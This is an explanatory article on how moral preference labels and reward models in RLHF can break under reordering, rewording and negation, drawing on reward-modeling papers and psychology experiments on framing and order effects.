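# Making moral preference labels and reward models agree under reordering, rewording and negation

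## Moral comparison labels, reward models and the three invariances

A moral preference label is a recorded judgment that one action or answer is morally better than another. AI developers collect these labels because people can often tell which of two options is better even when they can't state the rule behind their choice. They use the labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use the scores to train another model or select its outputs. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is one of the main ways to fit language models to human values.

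A label serves this purpose only if it depends on the options themselves. The same option should win when the two are swapped (order invariance) or when the case is described in equivalent words (framing invariance). Someone who calls one option better should also call the other worse when the question is reversed (negation invariance). People and models often fail these checks, so researchers have tried to repair the labels, or to build and train reward models so that the failures do not carry over.

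### From a comparison to a label

Moral labels come from fairly ordinary surveys. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) took short descriptions of actions from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They paired the descriptions at random and asked five crowd workers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, the actions were asking a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers judged the library request less ethical, and that became the label.

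Other studies ask for harder choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. OpenAI had participants rank four candidate answers to prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, and explain their choices. Each ranking contains six pairwise comparisons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset that pairs contested prompts with written criteria, so readers can see which answer a crowd preferred and why.

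Turning a judgment into a label loses much of the information. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic let crowd workers express the strength of a preference, then dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary and equally weighted, with no ties. Such labels don't record the order of the two answers or the wording of the question.

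Converting labels into training data can also hide which way the question was asked. Anthropic's workers chose the more helpful answer in one task, but in red-teaming, where people try to provoke bad behavior, they chose the more harmful one. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes using these choices to train a harmlessness model, which gives lower scores to more harmful answers. For the *Scruples* pairs, workers chose the less ethical action. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes using those pairs to train Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations, to pick the more morally preferable action. Both conversions assume that people's answers satisfy negation invariance, though this may well be a safe assumption for the toddler and the parsley.

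### How labels train a reward model

The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the case or prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the options, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of an option. The probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

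Equal scores give a probability of 0.50. A score gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 about 0.88.

Training runs the rule backwards. Given $N$ labels, each with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the developer adjusts the model's parameters $\phi$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x^{(k)},y_w^{(k)})-r_\phi(x^{(k)},y_l^{(k)})\big).$$

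A pair that the model ranks correctly by a gap of 2 adds about 0.13 to the sum. A pair that it ranks wrongly by the same gap adds about 2.13, so training adjusts the scores most for pairs where they contradict the label. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this sum the default objective for training reward models on pairwise data.

The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore changes no predicted preference, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. It describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences. Keswani and colleagues used the same method for the kidney choices. They scored each patient with a weighted sum of features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents, and estimated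 each participant's weights from that participant's choices.

The model is a strong simplification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between two scores matters, and there are no annotator effects. More important here, the formula has no term for the order of the options, the wording of the case or the direction of the question. A bias toward the first option mostly acts as noise and shrinks the score gaps if the developer randomizes the order, but if one kind of answer tends to come first, the bias raises that kind's scores and looks like a preference for it.

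### Pointwise reward models and pairwise judges

A pointwise reward model scores each answer separately. To compare two answers, a developer computes $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ and sees which is larger. If the scorer is deterministic, swapping the answers changes neither score, so their order cannot affect the result.

A pairwise judge takes both answers as one input and outputs a choice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) sets the two designs side by side, both starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The pointwise version uses the Bradley-Terry loss above. The pairwise version produces one number $s(x,y_0,y_1)$ for an ordered pair, and its loss is

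$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairwise}} = -\big[t\log\sigma(s(x,y_0,y_1)) + (1-t)\log(1-\sigma(s(x,y_0,y_1)))\big],$$

where $t$ records which position holds the better answer. For such a judge to be order-invariant, $s(x,A,B)$ has to equal $-s(x,B,A)$. Nothing in the loss guarantees this. The developers put the better answer in a random position, which removes one incentive to favor a position but does not force the two numbers to match.

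The mismatch can be very large. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RRM-7B, a pairwise reward model, scored 75.8 or 29.6 on one instruction-following benchmark, depending on the order of the answers.

People use pairwise judges mainly because comparing two items is sometimes easier or more reliable than scoring each in isolation, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes. Pointwise scoring also assumes that a preference depends on the quality of each item and not on any interaction between them, which *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states for images. This assumption fails for a labeler who thinks worse of a private conversation because a formal report was available.

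The pointwise design needs fewer evaluations than pairwise comparison. Using the formulas in *Think Before You Score* (2026), ranking 16 candidates takes 16 pointwise evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if each pair is compared in both orders.

Pointwise scoring guarantees only that swapping the two answers won't affect their scores. When a judge grades answers against a written rubric, the order of other parts of its prompt can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a cosmetic ordering choice changed the top-ranked candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts.

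### The three invariances as equations

Let $p_{+}(A \mid w, AB)$ be the probability that a labeler picks A as the *better* option when the case has wording $w$ and A comes first. The order $BA$ means that B comes first, and $p_{-}$ is the probability that the labeler picks an option as the *worse* one. The labeler must choose one option, so the probabilities of A and B sum to 1.

**Order invariance** requires
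$$p_{+}(A \mid w, AB) = p_{+}(A \mid w, BA),$$
and the same for $p_{-}$.

**Framing invariance** requires, for any wording $w'$ equivalent to $w$,
$$p_{+}(A \mid w, AB) = p_{+}(A \mid w', AB).$$

**Negation invariance** requires
$$p_{-}(A \mid w, AB) = 1 - p_{+}(A \mid w, AB),$$
and the same with B first.

In the framing condition, "equivalent" is hard to define. It is harder still for reward models, because a rewording can preserve meaning and still deserve a different score. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of wrapping an answer in quotation marks, which preserves its meaning but arguably worsens its style. The paper therefore mostly tests whether the *ranking* of two answers stays the same when both undergo the same change.

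### A nurse and a medication error

An invented case shows how the conditions come apart. A nurse finds that a colleague has made a harmless medication error. The nurse can report it (A) or speak to the colleague privately (B). A labeler sees the case many times, in one wording, and answers with these probabilities:

| Question | A comes first | B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | A 0.80, B 0.20 | A 0.50, B 0.50 |
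| Which is worse? | A 0.70, B 0.30 | A 0.40, B 0.60 |

Order invariance fails for both questions. Moving A from second place to first raises its chance of being chosen from 0.50 to 0.80 when the question is which option is better, and from 0.40 to 0.70 when the question is which is worse.

Negation invariance also fails, and the error is much larger when A comes first. In that order, the labeler picks A as better 80% of the time, so it should pick A as worse 20% of the time, but it does so 70% of the time. When B comes first, the labeler picks A as better 50% of the time and as worse 40% of the time, which is 10 points below the expected 50%. Position bias could explain part of the larger error, since coming first makes A more likely to be picked whichever question is asked. Separating position bias from the negation error requires a calculation using all four observed rates.

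The table contains no evidence about framing invariance, because the wording of the case never changes.

If a dataset kept only the majority answer from one of these four cells, its label would depend on which cell was used. Asking which is better with A first gives the label "reporting is better". Asking which is worse gives "speaking privately is better" with A first and "reporting is better" with B first. Asking which is better with B first gives a tie. A reward model trained on any one of these labels would get no information about the other results.

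### Consistency rates, flip rates and the noise floor

Most studies count verdicts rather than estimate probabilities for each case. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) define two rates, one for order and one for negation. The swap-consistency rate (they call the property commutativity) is the share of pairs on which the same option wins in both orders. The negation-consistency rate is the share of presentations on which reversing the question gives the opposite answer. Both rates run from 0 to 1.

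A flip rate is the share of cases in which a change that should not matter alters the verdict. For swaps, it is 1 minus the swap-consistency rate.

Flip rates are easy to misread because a labeler may give different verdicts even when exactly the same question is repeated. The noise floor is how often this happens. A labeler who tosses a fair coin satisfies all three equations but has a flip rate of 50%, equal to the noise floor. A labeler who always picks the first option has a noise floor of zero and a swap flip rate of 100%.

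The nurse case lies between these extremes. If each answer is an independent draw, the same option wins the "better" question in both orders with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.50$, so the swap flip rate is 50%. But asking the A-first version twice gives different answers 32% of the time, and asking the B-first version twice gives different answers 50% of the time. The average floor is therefore 41%, which leaves only 9 points for order. In general, if the two versions yield a given option with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the flip rate exceeds the average floor by $(p-q)^2$, which here is $0.30^2 = 0.09$.

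Under this formula, a shift of 30 percentage points in the labeler's answer probabilities raises the flip rate only 9 points above its floor, so even a flip rate with its floor subtracted understates the shift. The floor still matters, as the negation figures show. With A first, the answers to the two questions fail to match 62% of the time, 25 points above the floor of 37%. With B first, they fail to match 50% of the time, only one point above the floor of 49%.

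Real measurements also need to account for verdicts that flip when the same question is repeated. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 50 clinical dilemmas and asked each version ten times. They then subtracted the flip rate for identical repeats from the flip rate for each rewording. Paraphrases flipped under 9% of verdicts on average and identical repeats flipped 3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reversing the values in the case, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment, raised the flip rate sharply, as it should.

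van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, report floors for four models judging everyday disputes, from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, with a mean of 8.3%. Small surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and changing the narrator's point of view flipped 24.3%. The second figure is clearly above the floor. The first looks like pure noise, but this is less certain than it seems. The floor counts every dilemma on which three identical runs were not unanimous, while the flip rate compares one new run with the most common of the three verdicts. Three runs have more chances to disagree, so a like-for-like floor would be lower, and some of the 7.5% may be a real effect.

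Noise is harder to isolate in people. Keswani and colleagues found that participants changed their answer to a repeated kidney choice around 6% to 20% of the time, but the study reshuffled which patient appeared on the left at each repeat. In an earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants answered the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks, and the presentation order also varied. These results mix noise with order effects, and possibly with real changes of mind.

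Researchers also disagree about what a high floor means. The usual reading is that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts weakly prefers A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that reading for many cases but argue that some answers have no preference behind them at all. In their starkest example, an annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They also distinguish variation that depends on wording or order, which a reward model should not learn. Repeating a question can expose the instability, but judging which of these explanations fits requires looking at the content.

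A model with a low flip rate can still favor whoever tells the story. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training a model on moral argumentation cut its swap flip rate on ambiguous dilemmas from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the rate at which the model sided with the narrator in both tellings of a conflict, one from each side, only fell from 45.3% to 44.0%.

### Where a constraint can act

A developer who wants the equations to hold can intervene in the labels, in the model's structure or in the training loss.

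Work on the labels happens before training. In the nurse case, it could mean asking all four versions and merging or dropping the answers that conflict. Liu and colleagues use a more ambitious method, REPAIR, which estimates a ranking from noisy comparisons and generates a new set of comparisons free of contradictions.

A structural constraint makes certain failures impossible. For example, a pointwise reward model gives the same score gap between reporting and speaking privately in either order. But the constraint applies only to the model's output and doesn't remove bias from its training data. A pointwise model trained only on the A-first "better" answers would learn a gap of about 1.39, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.80. It would reproduce the labeler's position bias even though its own scores don't depend on order. The structure also doesn't prevent framing effects,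 because a reworded case is a different input.

A constraint in the training loss penalizes disagreement but does not rule it out. Wu and colleagues train reward models to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The penalty applies directly only to the paraphrases in the training data, but they found that the models were also more robust to other kinds of change.

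## How order and wording change people's moral verdicts

The amount of correction moral labels need depends on how much people's verdicts change with the order, wording or direction of a question. Psychologists and philosophers have tested for these changes for decades, mostly with hypothetical life-and-death dilemmas.

In most of the experiments, one group reads a case in one order or wording, another group reads the alternative version, and the researchers compare the answers. They often report the gap as Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

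Comparing groups that each see one version of a question doesn't give a flip rate, because nobody answers twice. Random wavering affects both groups alike, so on average it doesn't create a gap between them. But if the new order or wording moves some people one way and others the opposite way, the shifts cancel out, and the gap understates how many people would change their verdict.

### The order of cases

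Much of the evidence on order comes from the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push version (also called Footbridge), the only way to save the five is to push someone into the trolley's path. People tend to judge pushing more harshly than diverting the trolley.

In an early test, *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996) found that order affected people's answers when all the problems in a series involved a single kind of dilemma. Order had no major effect in two other series, with different dilemmas.

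Training in philosophy does not seem to reduce order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found order effects of similar size in all three. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, tabulates the results. In one set of dilemmas, participants judged whether killing one person as a side effect of saving five was morally equal to killing one as a means. Of those who saw the killing-as-a-means cases first, 70% thought the two were equal, compared with 54% of those who saw the side-effect cases first.

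In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and one harsher case, either Push or a version in which a lever drops the victim onto the track. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

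Order affected the ratings of Switch most. Its average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed the harsher case ($d = 0.62$), a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. The average rating changed from 4.8 to 4.3 for the lever version ($d = 0.31$) and from 5.5 to 5.2 for Push ($d = 0.18$).

Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on trolley problems or who said they already had a stable opinion. Ethics specialists were, if anything, more affected by order. When Switch came first, 26% of them rated the two cases as equal, compared with 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42%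 and 52%. The difference between these two groups could be due to chance, since the comparison included only 99 ethics specialists.

One result from the 2012 study did not replicate in the larger study. In 2012, the order of the cases also changed how many philosophers later endorsed the general principle that killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect (62% against 46%). In the larger study, there was no detectable difference (59% against 62%).

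These experiments vary the order in which people read cases, not the order of two options on a labeling form, so they test order invariance only indirectly. Still, the ratings imply a comparison between the cases. Among people who saw Push and Switch, 24% rated them equal when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. Almost all the others rated Push (or the lever version) as worse, and only about 2% of participants rated Switch as worse. The order moved about a fifth of people between "pushing is worse" and "they are the same", but it hardly ever changed which case they rated as worse. This would change many labels on a form that allows ties, but the effect may be much smaller on a form that forces a choice, depending on what the people who saw a tie would have picked.

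### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. The other group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The two certain options are equivalent, and so are the two gambles. Yet 72% chose the certain option in the first wording and 22% in the second.

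Wording also swayed philosophers at least as much as other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used a version with 800 lives at stake and a similar scenario about a nuclear meltdown. Among philosophers, 32% took the gamble when the options described people being saved and 79% when they described people dying. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. Each participant then saw the other scenario in the opposite wording, and those second answers were closer to an even split. This suggests that people carried over part of their first answer, and with it some of the effect of the first wording.

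Most framing effects are much smaller than the one in the original disease experiment. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description of a moral case with an equivalent negative one. The average effect between groups was $d = 0.50$. If opinion is otherwise evenly divided, that means roughly 60% of one group gives a verdict that 40% of the other group gives. The effect in the disease experiment, converted to the same scale, is well above 1.

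Even 0.50 is probably too high. Small studies with weak effects were rare in the literature, which suggests that many went unpublished. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this by adding 93 hypothetical missing studies to make the results symmetrical, which lowered the estimate to 0.22, or about 54% against 46%. This correction is uncertain because small studies may have found larger effects for some other reason, such as using stronger wordings.

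The average also comes from a narrow set of cases. In one of the paper's breakdowns, about 85% of the 243 effect sizes came from the original disease problem (116) or variations on it (91). The effect was slightly larger for the original problem (0.55) than for everything else (0.46). In the 25 results where no lives were at risk, it was 0.43, not significantly different from the life-and-death cases. So the effect isn't limited to epidemics, but there is little evidence from outside them.

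In the trolley problem, Petrinovich and O'Neill found that people were more willing to divert the trolley when the question was worded as saving the five than when it was worded as killing the one. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* later reported that the choices of 1,040 participants did not differ significantly between a positive and a negative wording, and that any effect was very small. The studies may have differed in ways that matter, so the newer result doesn't refute the older one, but it does show that such a change in wording can leave a group's verdict unchanged.

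Randomizing the order doesn't correct for framing effects, because a dataset usually contains each case in only one wording. If that wording shifts verdicts by 10 points, every label for the case contains the same shift, and asking more people doesn't remove it.

### How many verdicts change

Demaree-Cotton tried to use such results to estimate the probability that a given person's verdict would have been different in another order. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, a man lies about a defect to sell his car. Participants judged the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger. When the friend came first, 66% did. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton infers a 22% chance that order determined a participant's verdict.

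Across the 30 significant effects in her table, the average chance that a verdict would have stayed the same was 80%. She concludes that moral intuitions may well be reliable enough to trust without other evidence.

McDonald and colleagues object to reading a difference between groups this way, because the subtraction gives the share of people who changed their verdict only if nobody moves against the trend. In the car example, 22% is the smallest share who could have changed their verdict. The two groups' results would be the same if 34% of people moved one way and 12% the other, for a total of 46%. The data don't rule this out, though it would be odd for order to move so many people in opposite directions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, raise the same objection, so they asked the same people about both versions. They conclude that their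 results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

The selection of studies also affects the 80% average, in both directions. The average leaves out 12 comparisons in the table that found no significant effect, which makes verdicts look less stable than they are. It also leaves out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiments, because they asked people what they would choose rather than what was morally right. Including them would have lowered the average.

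Despite the paper's title, the average is weak evidence about wording, because 26 of the 30 effects come from changing the order of cases. The other four come from changing the person who acts from "Jim" or "John" to "you", and Demaree-Cotton doubts that this leaves the moral question unchanged. The 80% is best read as a rough figure for order effects in dilemmas where order has an effect.

Many datasets keep only the majority answer, so their labels also depend on whether the majority changes. In 9 of the 30 comparisons, the two versions had different majority verdicts. In one more, an 80% majority became an even split, and in the other 20 the majority verdict stayed the same. In the car example, "lying to a friend is worse" is the majority label in either order, but a model trained on the individual answers would learn a weaker preference from one order than from the other.

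### Reversing the question

People don't always answer opposite questions in opposite ways. Donald Rugg (1941) reported an experiment in which one sample of Americans was asked whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should allow them. In the first sample, 46% would forbid the speeches, while 62% of the second would not allow them. Bregje Holleman's later meta-analysis found that this forbid/allow asymmetry holds on average but varies widely between questions. One possible reason for the asymmetry is that "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", in which case the two questions are not exact opposites.

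Some preference-labeling tasks ask for the better option and others for the worse one, which raises a related problem. Shafir's *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993) tested whether people answer the two questions consistently. In its best-known problem, participants decided which of two divorcing parents should have sole custody of a child. Parent A was average in every way. Parent B had strong points, such as a very close relationship with the child, and weak points, such as a lot of work-related travel. Some participants said which parent they would award custody to, and others said which they would deny it to.

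Negation invariance requires the share of participants who award custody to Parent B and the share who deny it to add up to 100%. In the original study, 64% awarded custody to Parent B and 55% denied it, a total of 119%.

Shafir's explanation is that people look for reasons that fit the question, so they look for reasons in favor when choosing a parent and reasons against when rejecting one. Suppose Parent A's good and bad points are worth 1 and −1, and Parent B's are worth 5 and −5. If people who are choosing count bad points at half weight, A scores $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and B scores $5 - 2.5 = 2.5$, so they choose B. If people who are rejecting count good points at half weight, A scores $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ and B scores $2.5 - 5 = -2.5$, so they reject B, even though nobody's opinion of any single trait has changed.

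Replications using the original materials have mostly failed. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, a record of replication attempts, quotes Many Labs 2, a large international project, as finding a small effect in the opposite direction for the custody problem. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems showed effects similar to the original, two showed opposite effects and four showed none. The overall effect was $d = -0.01$.

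Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the traits had changed in meaning. In new ratings, people judged several traits that had been neutral in the original study, including average working hours, to be clearly positive. Shafir and Cheek then wrote a new version in which Parent A's traits were neutral by current ratings, and the effect came back.

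| Custody problem | Participants | Awarded to Parent B | Denied to Parent B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1993) | 170 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Same traits (2021) | 1,026 | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8% |
| Updated traits (2024) | 552 | 71% | 57% | 128% |

A second updated version, with 564 participants, gave a sum of 119%.

One of at least two rival explanations is the accentuation hypothesis, which Wedell proposed in 1997. It holds that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so differences between the options count for more when they choose. This predicts a sum above 100% when the option with mixed traits is the more attractive one and below 100% when it is the less attractive. The replication results fit that pattern fairly well. The sums were 113% and 119% in the two lottery problems that replicated, where the mixed option was popular, and 80% in a problem about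 voting for a candidate, where it was unpopular.

Simple mistakes would produce the same pattern, and Shafir and Cheek accept that response errors play a significant role. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the mixed option, and a share $e$ of those asked to reject misread the question and name their favorite. The share rejecting the mixed option is then $(1-e)(1-p) + ep$, and the sum of the two shares is

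$$p + (1-e)(1-p) + ep = 1 + e(2p-1).$$

A misreading rate between 20% and 26% would reproduce all three of those results, but it would not explain the updated custody problem, where two-thirds of the people asked to deny custody would have had to misread the question. Accentuation also has trouble explaining that problem, because a majority picked Parent B both when asked to award custody and when asked to deny it. If accentuation simply shrinks every difference when people reject, it can weaken a preference but can't reverse it, whereas Shafir's explanation allows for a reversal.

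The effect therefore seems real but hard to produce. It needs an option with marked strengths and weaknesses next to a bland one, and Shafir and Cheek had to test the traits beforehand to get that contrast. Most of the original problems were also about lotteries, vacations or ice cream, so the custody problem provides most of the evidence about moral judgments. Preference data could easily include similar pairs, such as a detailed, useful answer that contains a dangerous step and a polite refusal. Workers asked which answer is more harmful and workers asked which is better could both pick the detailed one. Reversing the "more harmful" labels to get "better" labels would then give the wrong result.

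### The labeling form

Changing the type of question can reverse a moral comparison. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants. When people rated acts separately, they judged killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one indirectly to save a few. When they saw the two acts side by side, the order reversed. This is probably because the number of lives saved is hard to evaluate alone but easy to compare, while direct killing looks bad even on its own. The verdict also depended on whether participants chose between the acts or did a matching task, in which people supply the value that would make two options equal.

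This is a more serious threat to labels than most of the order effects above, because it changes which act wins. A developer who collects separate ratings and turns them into pairs could get the opposite label from one who shows both acts together. Neither format is obviously correct. Side-by-side comparison makes the numbers easier to use, but it may give them more weight than people think they deserve.

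Researchers have found similar effects in real annotation work, though not for moral comparisons. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a form for labeling tweets as hate speech or offensive language. The share of tweets given each label differed considerably between versions, and so did the predictions of models trained on the resulting datasets. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) found that the labels also depended on the order in which annotators saw the tweets. The tweets and label names stayed the same throughout, so a developer could not detect these effects from the finished dataset alone.

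The form of a question can also change how strongly people hold a view without changing the view. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that this is a problem even if most verdicts are stable. When developers discard weak preferences, as Anthropic did, a wording that makes people less sure could remove a comparison from the training data without reversing anyone's answer.

### Which verdicts move most

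In nearly every experiment, order changes people's verdicts on Switch more than on Push. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel ran a small study, which Demaree-Cotton includes, with 25 people in each order. When the series began with the least acceptable case, the share saying that the trolley should not be diverted in Switch rose from 32% to 68%, while the share opposed to pushing rose only from 76% to 80%. Demaree-Cotton took results like this to mean that Push is immune to order effects. With hundreds of participants, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found an effect on Push, but it was less than a third the size of the effect on Switch.

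Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding 1 to a score gap moves an evenly split verdict from 50% to 73%, but moves a 95% verdict only to 98%. Lopsided verdicts can therefore look stable even when the underlying bias is the same. Majority labels will rarely change in such cases, but the bias can still affect a reward model that learns the size of the gap. Arithmetic doesn't as easily explain the average ratings in the 2015 study, because Push had room to move on the scale and still moved less.

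Demaree-Cotton also expects judgments about everyday moral questions to be more stable than judgments about trolley problems, because people have stronger opinions about everyday questions. Research outside ethics supports this, finding that framing effects tend to be smaller when people have strong attitudes, are personally involved or are judging extreme cases. But she notes that this still needs testing for moral judgments, and the philosophers who said they had stable opinions about the trolley problem were no less affected than the others. They may not have had the stable opinions they reported, or the trolley problem may be too finely balanced for a stable opinion to help.

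On this evidence, order and wording probably don't change the label for a pair like the library toddler and the parsley, where all five workers agreed. They are most likely to change labels on contested questions, which developers sometimes seek out, as OpenAI did for *CoVal*.

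## Which rewordings should leave a moral verdict unchanged

A changed verdict is evidence of an error only if the moral question is the same in both versions of a case. If a rewording changes the question, a reward model trained to ignore the rewording will learn to ignore a morally relevant difference. Developers therefore have to decide which versions are equivalent before they enforce any of the three invariances.

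### Description invariance

The classical principle, from rational choice theory, is what Tversky and Kahneman call invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). It holds that people's preferences between options should not depend on how the options are described. Invariance is one of the four main assumptions of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, and they regard it as the only one that every theorist accepts.

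One study asked respondents to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and 34 are still alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment but only 22 are alive after five years. When respondents saw these figures and the one-year survival rates, 18% preferred radiation. When they saw the same figures as deaths (for example, 10 from surgery and none from radiation), 44% did. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients. A moral verdict on which treatment a doctor should recommend should also be the same under both wordings, because the outcomes they describe are the same.

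It is harder to say when two descriptions are of the same problem. Tversky and Kahneman say they are if the decision maker would think so on reflection. The person should then make the same choice under both descriptions, even without reflecting. Tversky and Kahneman also say that a change of form that doesn't alter the outcome should not affect the choice.

People's judgments after reflection are a better guide than outcomes to which rewordings should leave a moral verdict unchanged. The trolley cases Push and Switch have the same outcome, yet many people who have thought hard about both still judge them differently. Under a rule based only on outcomes, these people would count as inconsistent, which would settle a real moral dispute by definition.

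Tversky and Kahneman also say that translating every description into a standard form before judging it would guarantee invariance. For the cancer treatments, this could mean listing both the deaths and the survivors. People do something similar automatically when they read, often forgetting whether a sentence was active or passive, but they don't do it with choices.

### Wording as evidence

Two statements are logically equivalent if each guarantees the truth of the other, as with "90% survive" and "10% die". But the speaker's choice between them can still give the listener information. Sher and McKenzie, in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), call two wordings information equivalent only if that choice gives the listener no information relevant to the decision. They argued in *Framing Effects and Rationality* (2008) that invariance should apply only to wordings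 that are equivalent in this stronger sense.

The argument takes one step of probability. Suppose $C$ is a fact that matters to the decision, and speakers choose wording $w$ over $w'$ more often when $C$ is true. By Bayes' theorem, $C$ is then more likely after hearing $w$ than after hearing $w'$:

$$P(w \mid C) > P(w \mid \text{not } C) \;\Rightarrow\; P(C \mid w) > P(C \mid w').$$

Speakers tend to mention whatever is more common than expected. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants rolled a black and white die six times and described the result. When half the rolls came up black, 83% described the result by its black rolls if the die had only one black side, compared with 36% if it had five. Listeners seem to know that speakers do this. When the experimenters asked for a "half-empty" cup, participants were more likely to hand over one that had started out full.

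The wording of a moral case can leak information in the same way. Suppose one labeler reads that a nurse skips the safety checklist on 10% of shifts, and another reads that the nurse follows it on 90%. Someone who doesn't know how often nurses usually skip the checklist could reasonably take the first wording as a sign that 10% is high, and judge the nurse more harshly. If the case also stated that most nurses skip the checklist on 10% of shifts, labelers would have much less to infer from the wording, and their verdicts should match.

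It is less clear that leakage explains the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full description of both programs, asked which they preferred, then had them describe both to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described that option in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If half of all speakers prefer the certain option, a listener who hears it described in terms of lives saved can infer a 63% chance that the speaker prefers it ($0.81/(0.81+0.48)$), and one who hears about deaths can infer a 27% chance. But most participants described the gamble using both lives saved and deaths, which the original experiment did not do, and Sher and McKenzie say they don't know how much leakage matters in the disease problem.

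Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, treats wording as implicit testimony, which a rational person should take into account. This may justify labelers in responding to the wording, but it is a poor reason to trust the resulting labels, because moral labels are supposed to record the labeler's own judgment. If labelers partly defer to whoever wrote the case, the writer's opinion enters the data many times and looks like independent agreement.

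The defense is even weaker if the developer chooses the wording at random, because the wording then carries no information about the case. Labelers who don't know this can reasonably respond to the wording, but the developer can still be right not to train on the difference. Telling labelers that the wording is random, or showing them both versions, would remove much of this conflict.

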